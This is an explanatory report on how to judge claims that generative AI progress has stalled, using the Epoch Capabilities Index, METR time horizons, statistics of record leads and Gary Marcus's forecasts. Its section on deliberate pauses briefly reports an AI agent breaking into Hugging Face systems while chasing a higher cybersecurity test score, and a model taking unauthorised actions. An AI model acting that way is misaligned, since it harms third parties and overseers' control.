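# Judging Short-Term Forecasts That Generative AI Has Stopped Improving

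## What people claim when they say AI has stopped improving, and how improvement is measured

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or program code on request. The best known are large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Since 2023, companies have released stronger versions several times a year. Over the same period, journalists, researchers and investors have repeatedly said that the improvement has ended or soon will, usually based on a few months of evidence, such as a release that disappointed people or a test on which scores had levelled off.

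Capability is what a model can do when someone uses it well, separate from its price, its popularity or its maker's profit. The frontier is the best model available at a given date, or the series of such models over time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

As of December 2026, frontier AI models are still improving. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, set a record on a widely used index of capability and scored above the earlier trend. Evaluators at the nonprofit METR also concluded that AI capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from a research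 institute's own work, and none met the standard the institute sets for an employee.

### Five claims that go by the name of "plateau"

The simplest claim is that AI has stalled, meaning that frontier capability has not improved since the start of some stated period. A single better model refutes this if the difference exceeds measurement error. A weaker claim is that AI has slowed down, with gains continuing at a lower rate than before. A slowdown takes more data to establish because it requires comparing two rates, and the result can depend on which earlier period one picks.

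Other people mean that progress fell short of a forecast, which is partly a claim about the forecaster. If a chief executive promised far too much, the best models can be improving faster than ever and still fall short.

Another claim is that capability will level off below some ceiling, typically human ability. This is a claim about the future, but people tend to defend it by pointing out that models are below the ceiling today. Results on the Remote Labor Index show why that isn't enough. The index measures how often AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software) finish real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or data analysis, to a standard that human judges rate at least as high as a paid professional's work. The best agent managed 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*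 gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some of that rise may come from the better supporting software that the testers gave the newer models. Still, the figures show a gain, with agents remaining below human professionals on most projects. Whether they will stay below remains open.

Anyone who claims that AI has reached a ceiling also has to name the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists several long-running tests, including image recognition and general knowledge, on which AI systems match or beat the human baseline, but it also reports that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks.

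The last claim is that each unit of training spending now buys less gain than it used to. This can be true even if progress hasn't slowed. Suppose the frontier gains 14 points a year on some index while spending on training grows 2.5-fold a year. (The multiple comes from Bogaart and colleagues, who report that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown at that rate since 2024; training budgets may grow faster or slower.) The first year's unit of spending buys 14 points. The second year's 2.5 units also buy 14 points, or 5.6 per unit, so returns have dropped by 60% while progress has stayed the same. Meanwhile, training a model to any fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimated that better software cuts the computation this takes about sixfold every year.

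Figures for the summer of 2026 show how some of the five claims can be true while others are false. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and it scored 162.5. No newer model had beaten that score when Epoch AI took its data on 1 September. The record was 150.0 a year earlier and 130.0 a year before that. A straight line through the recent record-holders, rising 14 points a year, projected a record of about 165 by the end of August.

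| Claim | Verdict on the scores of 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| No gain | True since 9 June; false over twelve months, in which the record rose 12.5 points |
| Slower gain | True against the year before (12.5 points after 20.0); false against the 6 points a year of earlier models |
| Gain below a forecast | True, if the forecast is the trend line: 162.5 against about 165 |
| Ceiling below human ability | Undecided: the index has no mark for human ability |
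| Less gain per unit of spending | Undecided: the scores come without spending figures |

Even the verdicts of "true" are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159.3 to 165.8, so Claude Opus 5, which followed in July with 161.6, could easily have been the better model. The 20-point year is also a poor baseline because it included the arrival of a new kind of model. Citing "twenty, then twelve and a half" as a sign that progress is running out therefore compares a normal year with an exceptional one. By 11 November the record was 174, above the 168 that the same trend line had projected. Epoch AI had changed its scoring method in between, but that moved the scores of stronger models by only about a point on average.

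### How companies build a model

A claim of a plateau may concern only one part of the process that produces a model, so the parts matter.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model goes through an enormous body of text, repeatedly predicting what comes next. After each prediction, a training program compares it with the actual text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right continuation slightly more probable. The model picks up grammar and chemistry because they help it predict the text, without being taught either directly. Until late 2024, developers improved models mostly by pretraining them with more text, more parameters and more computing power.

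The next stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to good scores more likely. A computer can do the checking in mathematics and programming, so a company can train models this way at great scale. This is much harder where success is vague or slow to show, as in choosing a direction for research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, links this difference to uneven progress, with continued gains on checkable tasks while models lag on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Someone who works mainly on such problems could honestly report little progress in a year when mathematicians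 saw a great deal.

The remaining part is the computation a model uses while it answers. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, writing out intermediate steps and dropping one approach to try another. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Longer reasoning generally improves answers but costs more, so the same model can get quite different scores depending on how long the tester lets it run.

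Because models can improve in three places, the frontier can keep advancing when one of them stalls. Epoch AI separates record-holding models into those with reasoning training and those without. The models without it improved by 6 ECI points a year up to GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025 and scored 137.6. The reasoning model o1, released the previous December, had already scored 142.7. Someone watching only the older kind of model would have put the frontier five points too low and its rate of improvement at less than half the rate that reasoning models went on to show. The comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, since pretraining may have improved in the same years, and companies seldom attribute a gain to one stage. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes that model's result to a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment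 (the work of making a model do what people intend).

### Pretraining loss

Engineers follow the first stage through the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The text is cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model gives a probability to every possible continuation, and the loss looks only at the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty for that token is −ln p, and the loss is the average penalty over the whole text:

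loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

If the text continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 50% gets a penalty of 0.69. The penalty is 0.11 for a model that gave it 90%, and 4.6 for one that gave it 1%. A lower loss is better because it means the model put a higher probability on what people wrote. Loss is also called log-perplexity. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is easier to picture. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, equivalent to choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.9 gives 6.7.

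Pretraining loss can't fall to zero, because people's sentences are not fully predictable, so the curve must flatten eventually even for a perfect learner. It is also measured only up to the end of pretraining, so a model may become far better at mathematics through later reinforcement learning with no change in its pretraining loss. A small fall in loss does not by itself show which tasks the model can now do that it couldn't before. Losses can be compared fairly only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way.

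### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful for a limited time, because very weak models all score near zero on it and very strong models all score near 100%. The second case is called saturation. The ECI addresses this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. Epoch AI counted 41 of them in a mid-2026 description of the index. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams.

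Its central assumption is that one number describes each model and two numbers describe each benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near that difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

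Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Under the formula, a model with an ECI of 150 would score σ(0.08 × 4.6), or 59%, on WeirdML and σ(0.21 × 4.6), or 72%, on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 140 would score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

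In practice the scores are known and the capability is not, so the calculation is done in reverse. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI implies a capability of 145.4 + ln(0.72/0.28)/0.21, and a score of 59% on WeirdML implies 145.4 + ln(0.59/0.41)/0.08. Both are about 150. Capabilities calculated from real scores never match this closely, so Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together by finding the values that best fit all the results, and publishes a 90% range with each model's score. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

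The same formula shows how a good benchmark stops registering progress as scores approach 100%. When ECI rises from 170 to 175, a third of a year's progress at the recent rate, the expected score on ARC-AGI rises only from 99.4% to 99.8%, which would look like a flat line on a chart.

ECI units are arbitrary, so scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum score. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so a straight line over time represents steady progress and a bend represents a change of pace. How well the scale achieves this is debatable, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, warns that the difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably overestimated.

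A single score per model also hides differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A mathematician and a programmer could therefore have disagreed about whether the frontier had just moved, and each been right about their own work.

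### The time horizon

METR measures the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds in 50% of attempts. It collects tasks, mostly in software and research, and times skilled professionals on many of them. The human time for a task, t, is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If METR has no timed attempt for a task, it estimates t. Models then try the same tasks, and METR counts each result as a success or a failure.

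Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the decline. In the formula from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025):

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

The fit finds two numbers for each model. The first is h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%. The second is β, which sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The formula closely resembles the ECI formula, except that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people need to complete it, while Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how models do on it.

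Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model on this measure in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) quotes these figures from METR. They determine the curve, since it has only two parameters. With natural logarithms, β is ln 4 divided by ln(59/15), which is very nearly 1, so the odds of success are approximately h to t. For a four-hour task the odds are 59 to 240, a success rate of about 20%. For an eight-hour task the rate is about 11%. A model with a "one-hour horizon" therefore fails at some tasks shorter than an hour and succeeds at some longer ones.

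The horizon refers to how long a task takes a human, but it can also be misread as how long a model can work on its own. The model is usually much quicker than the human. The estimates are also imprecise. In early 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With intervals this wide, a 10% difference between a new model and the last one is not evidence that models have improved or got worse. Horizons also vary widely by field, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen.

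Horizons have grown exponentially, so people plot them on a logarithmic scale, where steady progress means a constant doubling time. Progress has slowed if the doubling time lengthens and stalled if the horizon stops growing. METR put the long-run doubling time at six or seven months, but horizons had just grown about sixfold in nine months, a doubling time of about three and a half months. Whether equal multiples represent equal progress is disputed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

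The choice between these scales can reverse a conclusion, most clearly one about returns to spending. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. In the earlier example, the frontier gains 14 points a year while spending grows 2.5-fold, so the return per unit of spending falls from 14 points to 5.6. But 14 points are 2.8 doublings, or about a sevenfold increase, so a one-hour horizon grows to seven hours and then to 49. The first unit of spending buys six extra hours. The next 2.5 units buy 42, or about 17 hours each, so the return per unit nearly triples.

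## GPT-4's year as the top model: how long a flat stretch must last to mean something

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no released model beat its ECI score until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did 352 days later, on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI later compared the leads of all record-holders up to June 2026 and found that no other lead reached 100 days. OpenAI's o1 came closest with 98 days, followed by o1-mini with 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 84. From Claude 3 Opus onwards, 17 models took the top spot and kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

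At the start of 2024, the best available model was more than nine months old. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, expected that year to bring more models of GPT-4's class and no massive advance. Looking back in 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two readings of the long lead: GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals needed a year to match, or competition has become much fiercer since, with smaller but more frequent jumps.

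Scores from 2023 fit the reading that GPT-4 was an outlier. In a set of scores from Epoch AI that runs to December 2025, GPT-4 has 125.8 and Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, has 119.2. Less than eight months after Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6. Anthropic's 7.4-point gain didn't show in the record because the company had started so far behind. All of these scores are quite uncertain, but after an unusually strong release, one would expect the record to stand still while rivals catch up.

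### What came after

In the year after GPT-4's release, the record rose by only 0.8 points, the margin by which Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4. Over the next ten months it rose by almost 16 points. GPT-4o reached 128.3 in May 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 in June, o1-mini 136.4 in September and o1 142.3 in December. A forecast that the flat year would continue was clearly wrong by September.

Time horizons show a similar pattern. METR's estimates, which Epoch AI reproduces, give GPT-4 a horizon of 5.4 minutes, Claude 3 Opus 6.4 minutes and o1 39 minutes. From GPT-4 to o1 the horizon grew 7.3-fold in 21 months, doubling roughly every seven months, which is close to METR's long-run rate. Growth in 2024 made up for the flat year, so someone who saw only the two endpoints would not have suspected one. A GPT-4 version from November 2023 hinted at progress during the flat year, with a horizon of 8.6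 minutes, but the interval ran from 4 to 16 minutes and the next version, in January, was back at 5.4.

### How often a long lead happens by chance

Records come at irregular intervals even if progress is steady, because companies release models when the models are ready. The 16 completed leads from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, which took the lead in April 2026, averaged 49 days, or seven weeks. As a rough model, if records arrive at random at that average rate, the chance that a lead lasts longer than t weeks is e^(−t/7).

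The chance that a lead lasts at least 14 weeks, as o1's did, is about 14%, or one in seven. At seven or eight records a year, there should be about one lead that long every year even with no slowdown, so three months without a new record is ordinary. A six-month gap has a 2.4% chance per lead and should occur once every five or six years.

At the later pace, a model would have less than a one in a thousand chance of staying on top for 352 days, as GPT-4 did. Luck can't explain that, so conditions in 2023 must have been different. Companies released fewer strong models, or GPT-4 was further ahead, or both. The percentages are only a guide, because releases aren't fully random. Companies watch each other and often respond to a rival's launch with their own.

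### How many months of scores a verdict needs

The calculation above uses only release dates. The scores contain more information, and with a few assumptions we can calculate how much time must pass before they can show a stall.

Suppose the frontier normally rises 15 points a year, which is close to the recent rate, and a new top model appears every seven weeks. Suppose also that scores scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two thirds land within 2 points of it. This agrees with the 90% range for Claude Fable 5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.0.

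An analyst collects scores for a period of T years and fits a straight line to them by least squares, the standard method. The slope of that line estimates the rate of progress. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is

SE = s / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where s is the scatter, tᵢ is the release date of model i, and t̄ is the average of the dates. The sum under the root gets larger with more models and with dates that lie further apart, and a larger sum means a more precise slope.

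The number of models is n = T/d, where d is the time between releases. With d at seven weeks, or 0.134 years, a full year contains about 7.5 models.

For dates spread evenly over a period of length T, the average squared distance from the middle is T²/12. Multiplying by the number of models gives the whole sum:

Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² = (T/d) × T²/12 = T³/(12d)

Putting this into the first formula gives

SE = s√(12d) / T^1.5 = 2 × √(12 × 0.134) / T^1.5 ≈ 2.5 / T^1.5 points a year

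Doubling the period doubles the number of models and spreads them over twice as much time, so the standard error falls by a factor of 2.8 (2 to the power of 1.5).

A common rule is to accept a difference once it reaches two standard errors. If the old trend still holds, the fitted slope will fall that far below it only about 2% of the time. In a total stall the true rate is 0, which is 15 points a year below the trend. Setting 2 × 2.54/T^1.5 equal to 15 gives T^1.5 = 0.34, so T is 0.49 years, or about six months. If the rate has halved, the difference is 7.5 points a year, so T^1.5 is 0.68 and T is 0.77 years, or about nine months.

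| Months of data | Standard error (points a year) | Total stall, in standard errors from the trend | Halved rate, in standard errors from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 3.0 |

After three months, the estimate is nearly worthless. Its standard error is 20, so the fitted slope could easily be zero or 30 when the true rate is 15.

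Six and nine months are also somewhat short. At exactly two standard errors, the estimated slope is as likely to land above the cut-off as below it, so the analyst would catch a real stall only half the time. Catching one 80% of the time takes about seven and a half months, and catching a halved rate that often takes nearly twelve. Even these waits are long enough only if the analyst already knows the scatter. Six months contain about four models, and estimating the scatter from the same four scores weakens the test, so each wait must be extended by about one more model.

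The calculation fits a new line and ignores where the old trend stood when the period began. Someone who knew that starting level exactly could measure how far each new model falls below the old line, which would shorten the waits to about four months for a stall and six for a halved rate. In practice, nobody knows the level exactly. People also tend to choose the starting point after noticing a flat stretch, usually at a model that did exceptionally well, which makes false verdicts more likely.

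*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the research behind the ECI, includes a similar test. It simulates a sudden doubling in the speed of progress, a change as large as a total stall but in the opposite direction. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two or three months, much sooner than six, but it also raised many false alarms. When nothing had changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. It did so whenever the slope after the suspected break was sufficiently larger than the slope before it, without a test of significance. The researchers recommend using the method to flag possible changes for closer study.

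The same simulations also support the formula on the effect of noise. Raising the noise eightfold made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. In the formula, the wait grows with the scatter to the power of 2/3, so an eightfold increase makes it 4 times as long. The match is this close partly by luck, since the detection rules differ, but noise clearly matters a great deal, and in the simulations it mattered more than the size of the acceleration.

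### Why 2023 needed a longer wait

The assumptions above describe 2025 and 2026. In 2023, strong models were rarer, scores were noisier and the trend was slower. Each of these differences means that a flat stretch had to last longer to be meaningful evidence that improvement had stopped.

The required wait grows with the cube root of the time between releases, so it becomes about one and a half times as long if a serious contender for the top appears every 26 weeks instead of every seven. The 90% range is 114.6 to 132.7 for GPT-4's score and 118.3 to 131.0 for Claude 3 Opus's, which correspond to standard deviations of about 5.5 and 4 points. A stall is also harder to see against a slow trend, and Epoch AI estimates the rate before April 2024 at about 8 points a year.

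| Assumptions | Wait to detect a total stall | Wait to detect a halved rate |
|---|---|---|
| Release every 7 weeks, scatter 2, trend 15 | 6 months | 9 months |
| Release every 26 weeks, scatter 2, trend 15 | 9 months | 14 months |
| Release every 26 weeks, scatter 4, trend 15 | 14 months | 23 months |
| Release every 26 weeks, scatter 4, trend 8 | 22 months | 35 months |

GPT-4's lead lasted less than 12 months. Under the assumptions in the last row, an observer in February 2024 had waited little more than half the time needed to conclude that progress had stalled, and could not have detected that the rate of improvement had halved until 2026.

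Comparing the two models directly leads to the same answer. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-4. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is nearly 7 points, so the true gain could plausibly be 8 points, a full year of normal progress. But the models were scored on many of the same tests, so their errors probably overlap, which would make the real uncertainty smaller. Epoch AI has since adopted a statistical method that allows direct comparisons between models, described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026).

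### The trouble with record scores

The formula holds only if the analyst includes every new top-end model, whether or not it sets a record. Most charts of the frontier show only the record-holders, so the formula is wrong for them.

The worst problem is that a total stall produces no new records, so an analyst waiting for a flat run of points will never see one. A line through the existing records keeps its old slope however long the stall lasts, unless the analyst also counts the months without a new record as evidence. The calculation with e^(−t/7) is a simple way to do that.

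Measurement error can also make the record score rise when models aren't improving. The formula treats errors as independent and as likely to be too low as too high. But a model with an unluckily low score never sets a record, while one with a luckily high score does, and its inflated score stands until another model beats it. Suppose five equally capable models come out seven weeks apart, and their scores have a scatter of 2 points. Between the first model and the fifth, the best score so far rises by 2.3 points on average. A chart of records would then show progress of about 4 points a year, even though the models had not improved at all.

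Scoring errors can also hide progress. If a record-holder's score is 5 points too high and the true frontier rises 8 points a year, the frontier takes more than seven months to reach that score. A model that really is 5 points above the trend causes the same delay. GPT-4 may have had an inflated score, a real lead, or some of both.

The start of a flat stretch can move when Epoch AI updates its scores. It re-estimates all of them together when new results come in, so a model's score can shift even if nobody has tested it again. In the scores behind Epoch AI's comparison of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, had 161.3 and Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, had 161.0, so the current record dated from April. In the scores of 1 September, Claude Fable 5 held the record, so the flat stretch began 47 days later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 84-day lead also depends on which scores are used.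 In the scores up to December 2025 it never led, because Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had released a month earlier, was 2.3 points ahead.

The top spot still means something, but it's a poor basis for a test. It is better to pick the leading companies in advance, include each new flagship model they release, and fit the line to all of those models.

### What release dates leave out

A company has usually had a model for some time before it lets outsiders use it, and the delay varies. So even a completely accurate index of released models doesn't show exactly what AI can do.

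o1, for example, held the second-longest lead on the ECI, 98 days from 17 December 2024. Three days into that lead, OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, which it released on 16 April 2025, according to the dates in Epoch AI's data. So for almost all of o1's lead, OpenAI had already shown the public a stronger model. The version it announced may have differed from the one that Epoch AI later scored about 4.5 points above o1. Still, much of this flat stretch was due to the delay between o3's announcement and its release.

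In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could discover software vulnerabilities by itself. The July 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* reports that partner organisations had been using it to find and fix bugs before any public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record from before the model. This count was the first visible sign of a better model. The public record-holders on the ECI did not show the improvement, because the index lists an early version of the model without a score.

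Companies also choose how to divide their progress into releases. In the extended scores, GPT-3.5 led from 15 March 2022 until GPT-4 replaced it 364 days later with a jump of 7 points. If that is right, GPT-4's year as the top model followed another year that was just as flat. However, scores for 2022 models rest on few tests, and Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that any of them led for so long. The measured rate of improvement also depends on where one stops counting. The record rose 7 points in the year up to GPT-4's release, close to the trend of about 8 points a year, but only 8 points in the nearly two years up to Claude 3 Opus, about half the trend.

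OpenAI later released models in smaller steps. Excluding the more expensive Pro versions, it released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 with a score of 153.8, GPT-5.3 Codex in February with 155.9, GPT-5.4 in March with 156.2 and GPT-5.5 in April with 158.6. If it had released only the first and last of these, its score would have stayed flat for 133 days and then jumped by almost 5 points. Commentators might have written about a plateau in March and a breakthrough in April, even though capability at the end would have been the same.

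Governments can also cause gaps. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes both cases. Such limits keep people from using an existing model but don't directly affect what the next one will be able to do.

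### Deliberate pauses

A company can also slow down on purpose, and in 2026 the two leading ones did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused model training after an AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave its pretraining researchers safety work.

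These pauses fell in or near the summer stretch when no model beat Claude Fable 5, from 9 June to at least 1 September. They needn't be the reason for it, because a pause in training mostly delays models that are still months from release, and at a steady pace about one lead in five or six would last 84 days anyway. GPT-6 Astra then raised the record to 166, in the scores that Lee reports, and the record was at 174 by 11 November. The ECI was too coarse to show any effect the pauses may have had on the frontier.

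On 30 November Anthropic announced a further slowdown. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its models' security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei rules out any incident as the reason. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop to AI development but argues for slowing down enough to get through a dangerous period safely.

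The two measures would look quite different in the data. Even if the training delay set Anthropic back a full six weeks, the loss would be 1.6 ECI points at 14 points a year, which is less than the scatter of a single score. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a modelled estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, and considers that figure slightly too low. The pause on releases can have a much larger visible effect. If it lasts six months while training continues, Anthropic's public line will be flat for long enough to be mistaken for a stall under the two-standard-error rule, even though its unreleased models will have improved by 7 points.

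The models released after a flat stretch help to tell these cases apart. If only releases paused, the next model should jump to near the old trend line, making up for the lost months. If research itself paused, progress should resume at the old rate, along a line parallel to the old one but below it. If progress has stalled for technical reasons, the next model should score about the same as the last. But this evidence arrives only at the end of the flat stretch, after most of the articles about a plateau have appeared.

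Announcements come earlier, but outsiders can't easily check them. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and be using its computers for later training stages, as it would have done anyway. A company whose progress had stalled would also have a motive to call the stall caution. That is hard to believe of Anthropic in November 2026, because it had set a record well above the trend three weeks earlier, but the possibility will matter in other cases.

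Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one of them holds back, a rival should soon set the next record. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart reported Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. For the record to stay flat for more than a few months, several companies would therefore have to stall or pause at once. Shared technical limits or an agreement between the companies could cause that. Axios reports that the frontier companies have signed a joint letter in favour of pacing.

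## Gary Marcus's yearly predictions, 2024 to 2026

Gary Marcus posted seven predictions for 2024 shortly after Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead, and he followed them with lists for 2025 and 2026. He also grades his own predictions, which few people on either side of the argument do, so he is the easiest well-known sceptic to check.

The predictions of 10 March 2024 were:

1. Seven to ten GPT-4 level models.
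2. No massive advance ("no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5").
3. Price wars.
4. Very little moat for anyone (a moat is an advantage that rivals can't easily copy).
5. No robust solution to hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.
6. Modest lasting corporate adoption.
7. Modest profits, split seven to ten ways.

At the end of the year, Marcus wrote in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that all seven were "pretty much right on the money". He added that this might need a caveat for OpenAI's o3, which the company had announced in December but not yet released. The same post makes 25 predictions for 2025, 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. In December 2025, Marcus counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct and published his predictions for 2026.

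The table sorts the main items. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can match people at almost any mental work.

| List | Capability | Business, policy and society | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Seven to ten GPT-4 level models; no massive advance; hallucinations unsolved | Price wars; little moat; modest adoption; modest profits | None |
| 2025, high confidence | No system solves more than four of ten set tasks; unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors persist; agents unreliable; humanoid robots still poor at judging situations | Modest profits; little US regulation; weak safety institutes; OpenAI previews products early; few radiologists replaced; driverless cars in few cities; copyright suits; rising power use; under 10% of workers replaced | No AGI in 2025 |
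| 2025, medium or low confidence | Video models still get physics wrong; perhaps no "GPT-5 level" model | Little moat; few users for o3; tentative adoption; perhaps falling valuations; more interest in hybrid AI; perhaps a large cyberattack | None |
| 2026 | Home robots remain demonstrations | More work on new approaches; 2025 remembered as the peak of the bubble; a growing backlash | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 |

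In the seventeenth high-confidence item for 2025, Marcus only reaffirms three forecasts he had made an hour before OpenAI announced o3. Of the other sixteen, six concern what AI can do, and in five of those six he predicts that a known weakness will persist. Only one of the 25 items is about whether the frontier will make a big jump, and Marcus listed it under low confidence. His list for 2026 has nothing on language models short of AGI. It ends with a forecast that he will do worse than before, because researchers had become more open to new ideas, which might bring real progress.

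So the lists contain much less about a stall than you would expect from Marcus's reputation. The items that do concern a stall are worth testing separately.

### "No massive advance" and "GPT-4 level"

The 2024 prediction of no massive advance comes closest to forecasting a stall. Marcus didn't say how large an advance had to be to count as massive, and his parenthetical remark about GPT-5 named a product, so OpenAI could make a large advance under another name. It did so with o1 in 2024, a year in which it didn't release GPT-5.

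Between Marcus's prediction and the end of the year, the ECI record rose by almost 16 points, to o1's 142.3. The gain was more than twice that from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although scores for models that old are uncertain. METR's time horizon grew about sixfold from Claude 3 Opus to o1. Neither figure includes o3, so the asterisk should go on o1, which people could already use. Benchmarks arguably favour tasks with checkable answers, where reasoning models gain most, and the jump in everyday use was probably smaller. Even so, "no massive advance" looks wrong to me on any broad measure available at the time.

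Marcus's narrower claim about GPT-5 was risky, because in January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of a GPT-5 release before 2025 at 76%. He reduced the risk by adding "or disappointing GPT-5", so the claim would also hold if the model came out and disappointed.

At the end of 2024, Marcus concluded that "we are still basically surrounded by GPT-4 level models with incremental changes". Whether that is right depends on what "GPT-4 level" means. If it means trained with at least as much computing power as GPT-4, there were more than twenty such models by the end of 2024, from over ten companies, and his prediction of "seven to ten" was too low. If it means having a similar score, GPT-4o qualifies at 128.3, but o1 doesn't because it scores above 132.7, the top of GPT-4's 90% range. Marcus also pointed out that OpenAI thought nothing it had made was worthy of the GPT-5 label. If that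 is the test, every 2024 model counts as "GPT-4 level", however good it is, until OpenAI decides to use the GPT-5 name.

The count of more than twenty comes from a critic who, at Marcus's request, scored the seven predictions on an online forum and gave him 3.25 points out of seven. Marcus got a full point each for price wars and hallucinations, 0.8 for the lack of a moat, 0.35 for the number of models and 0.1 for profits. He got nothing for "no massive advance" or for adoption. The critic conceded that one could argue for four points, or at a stretch five.

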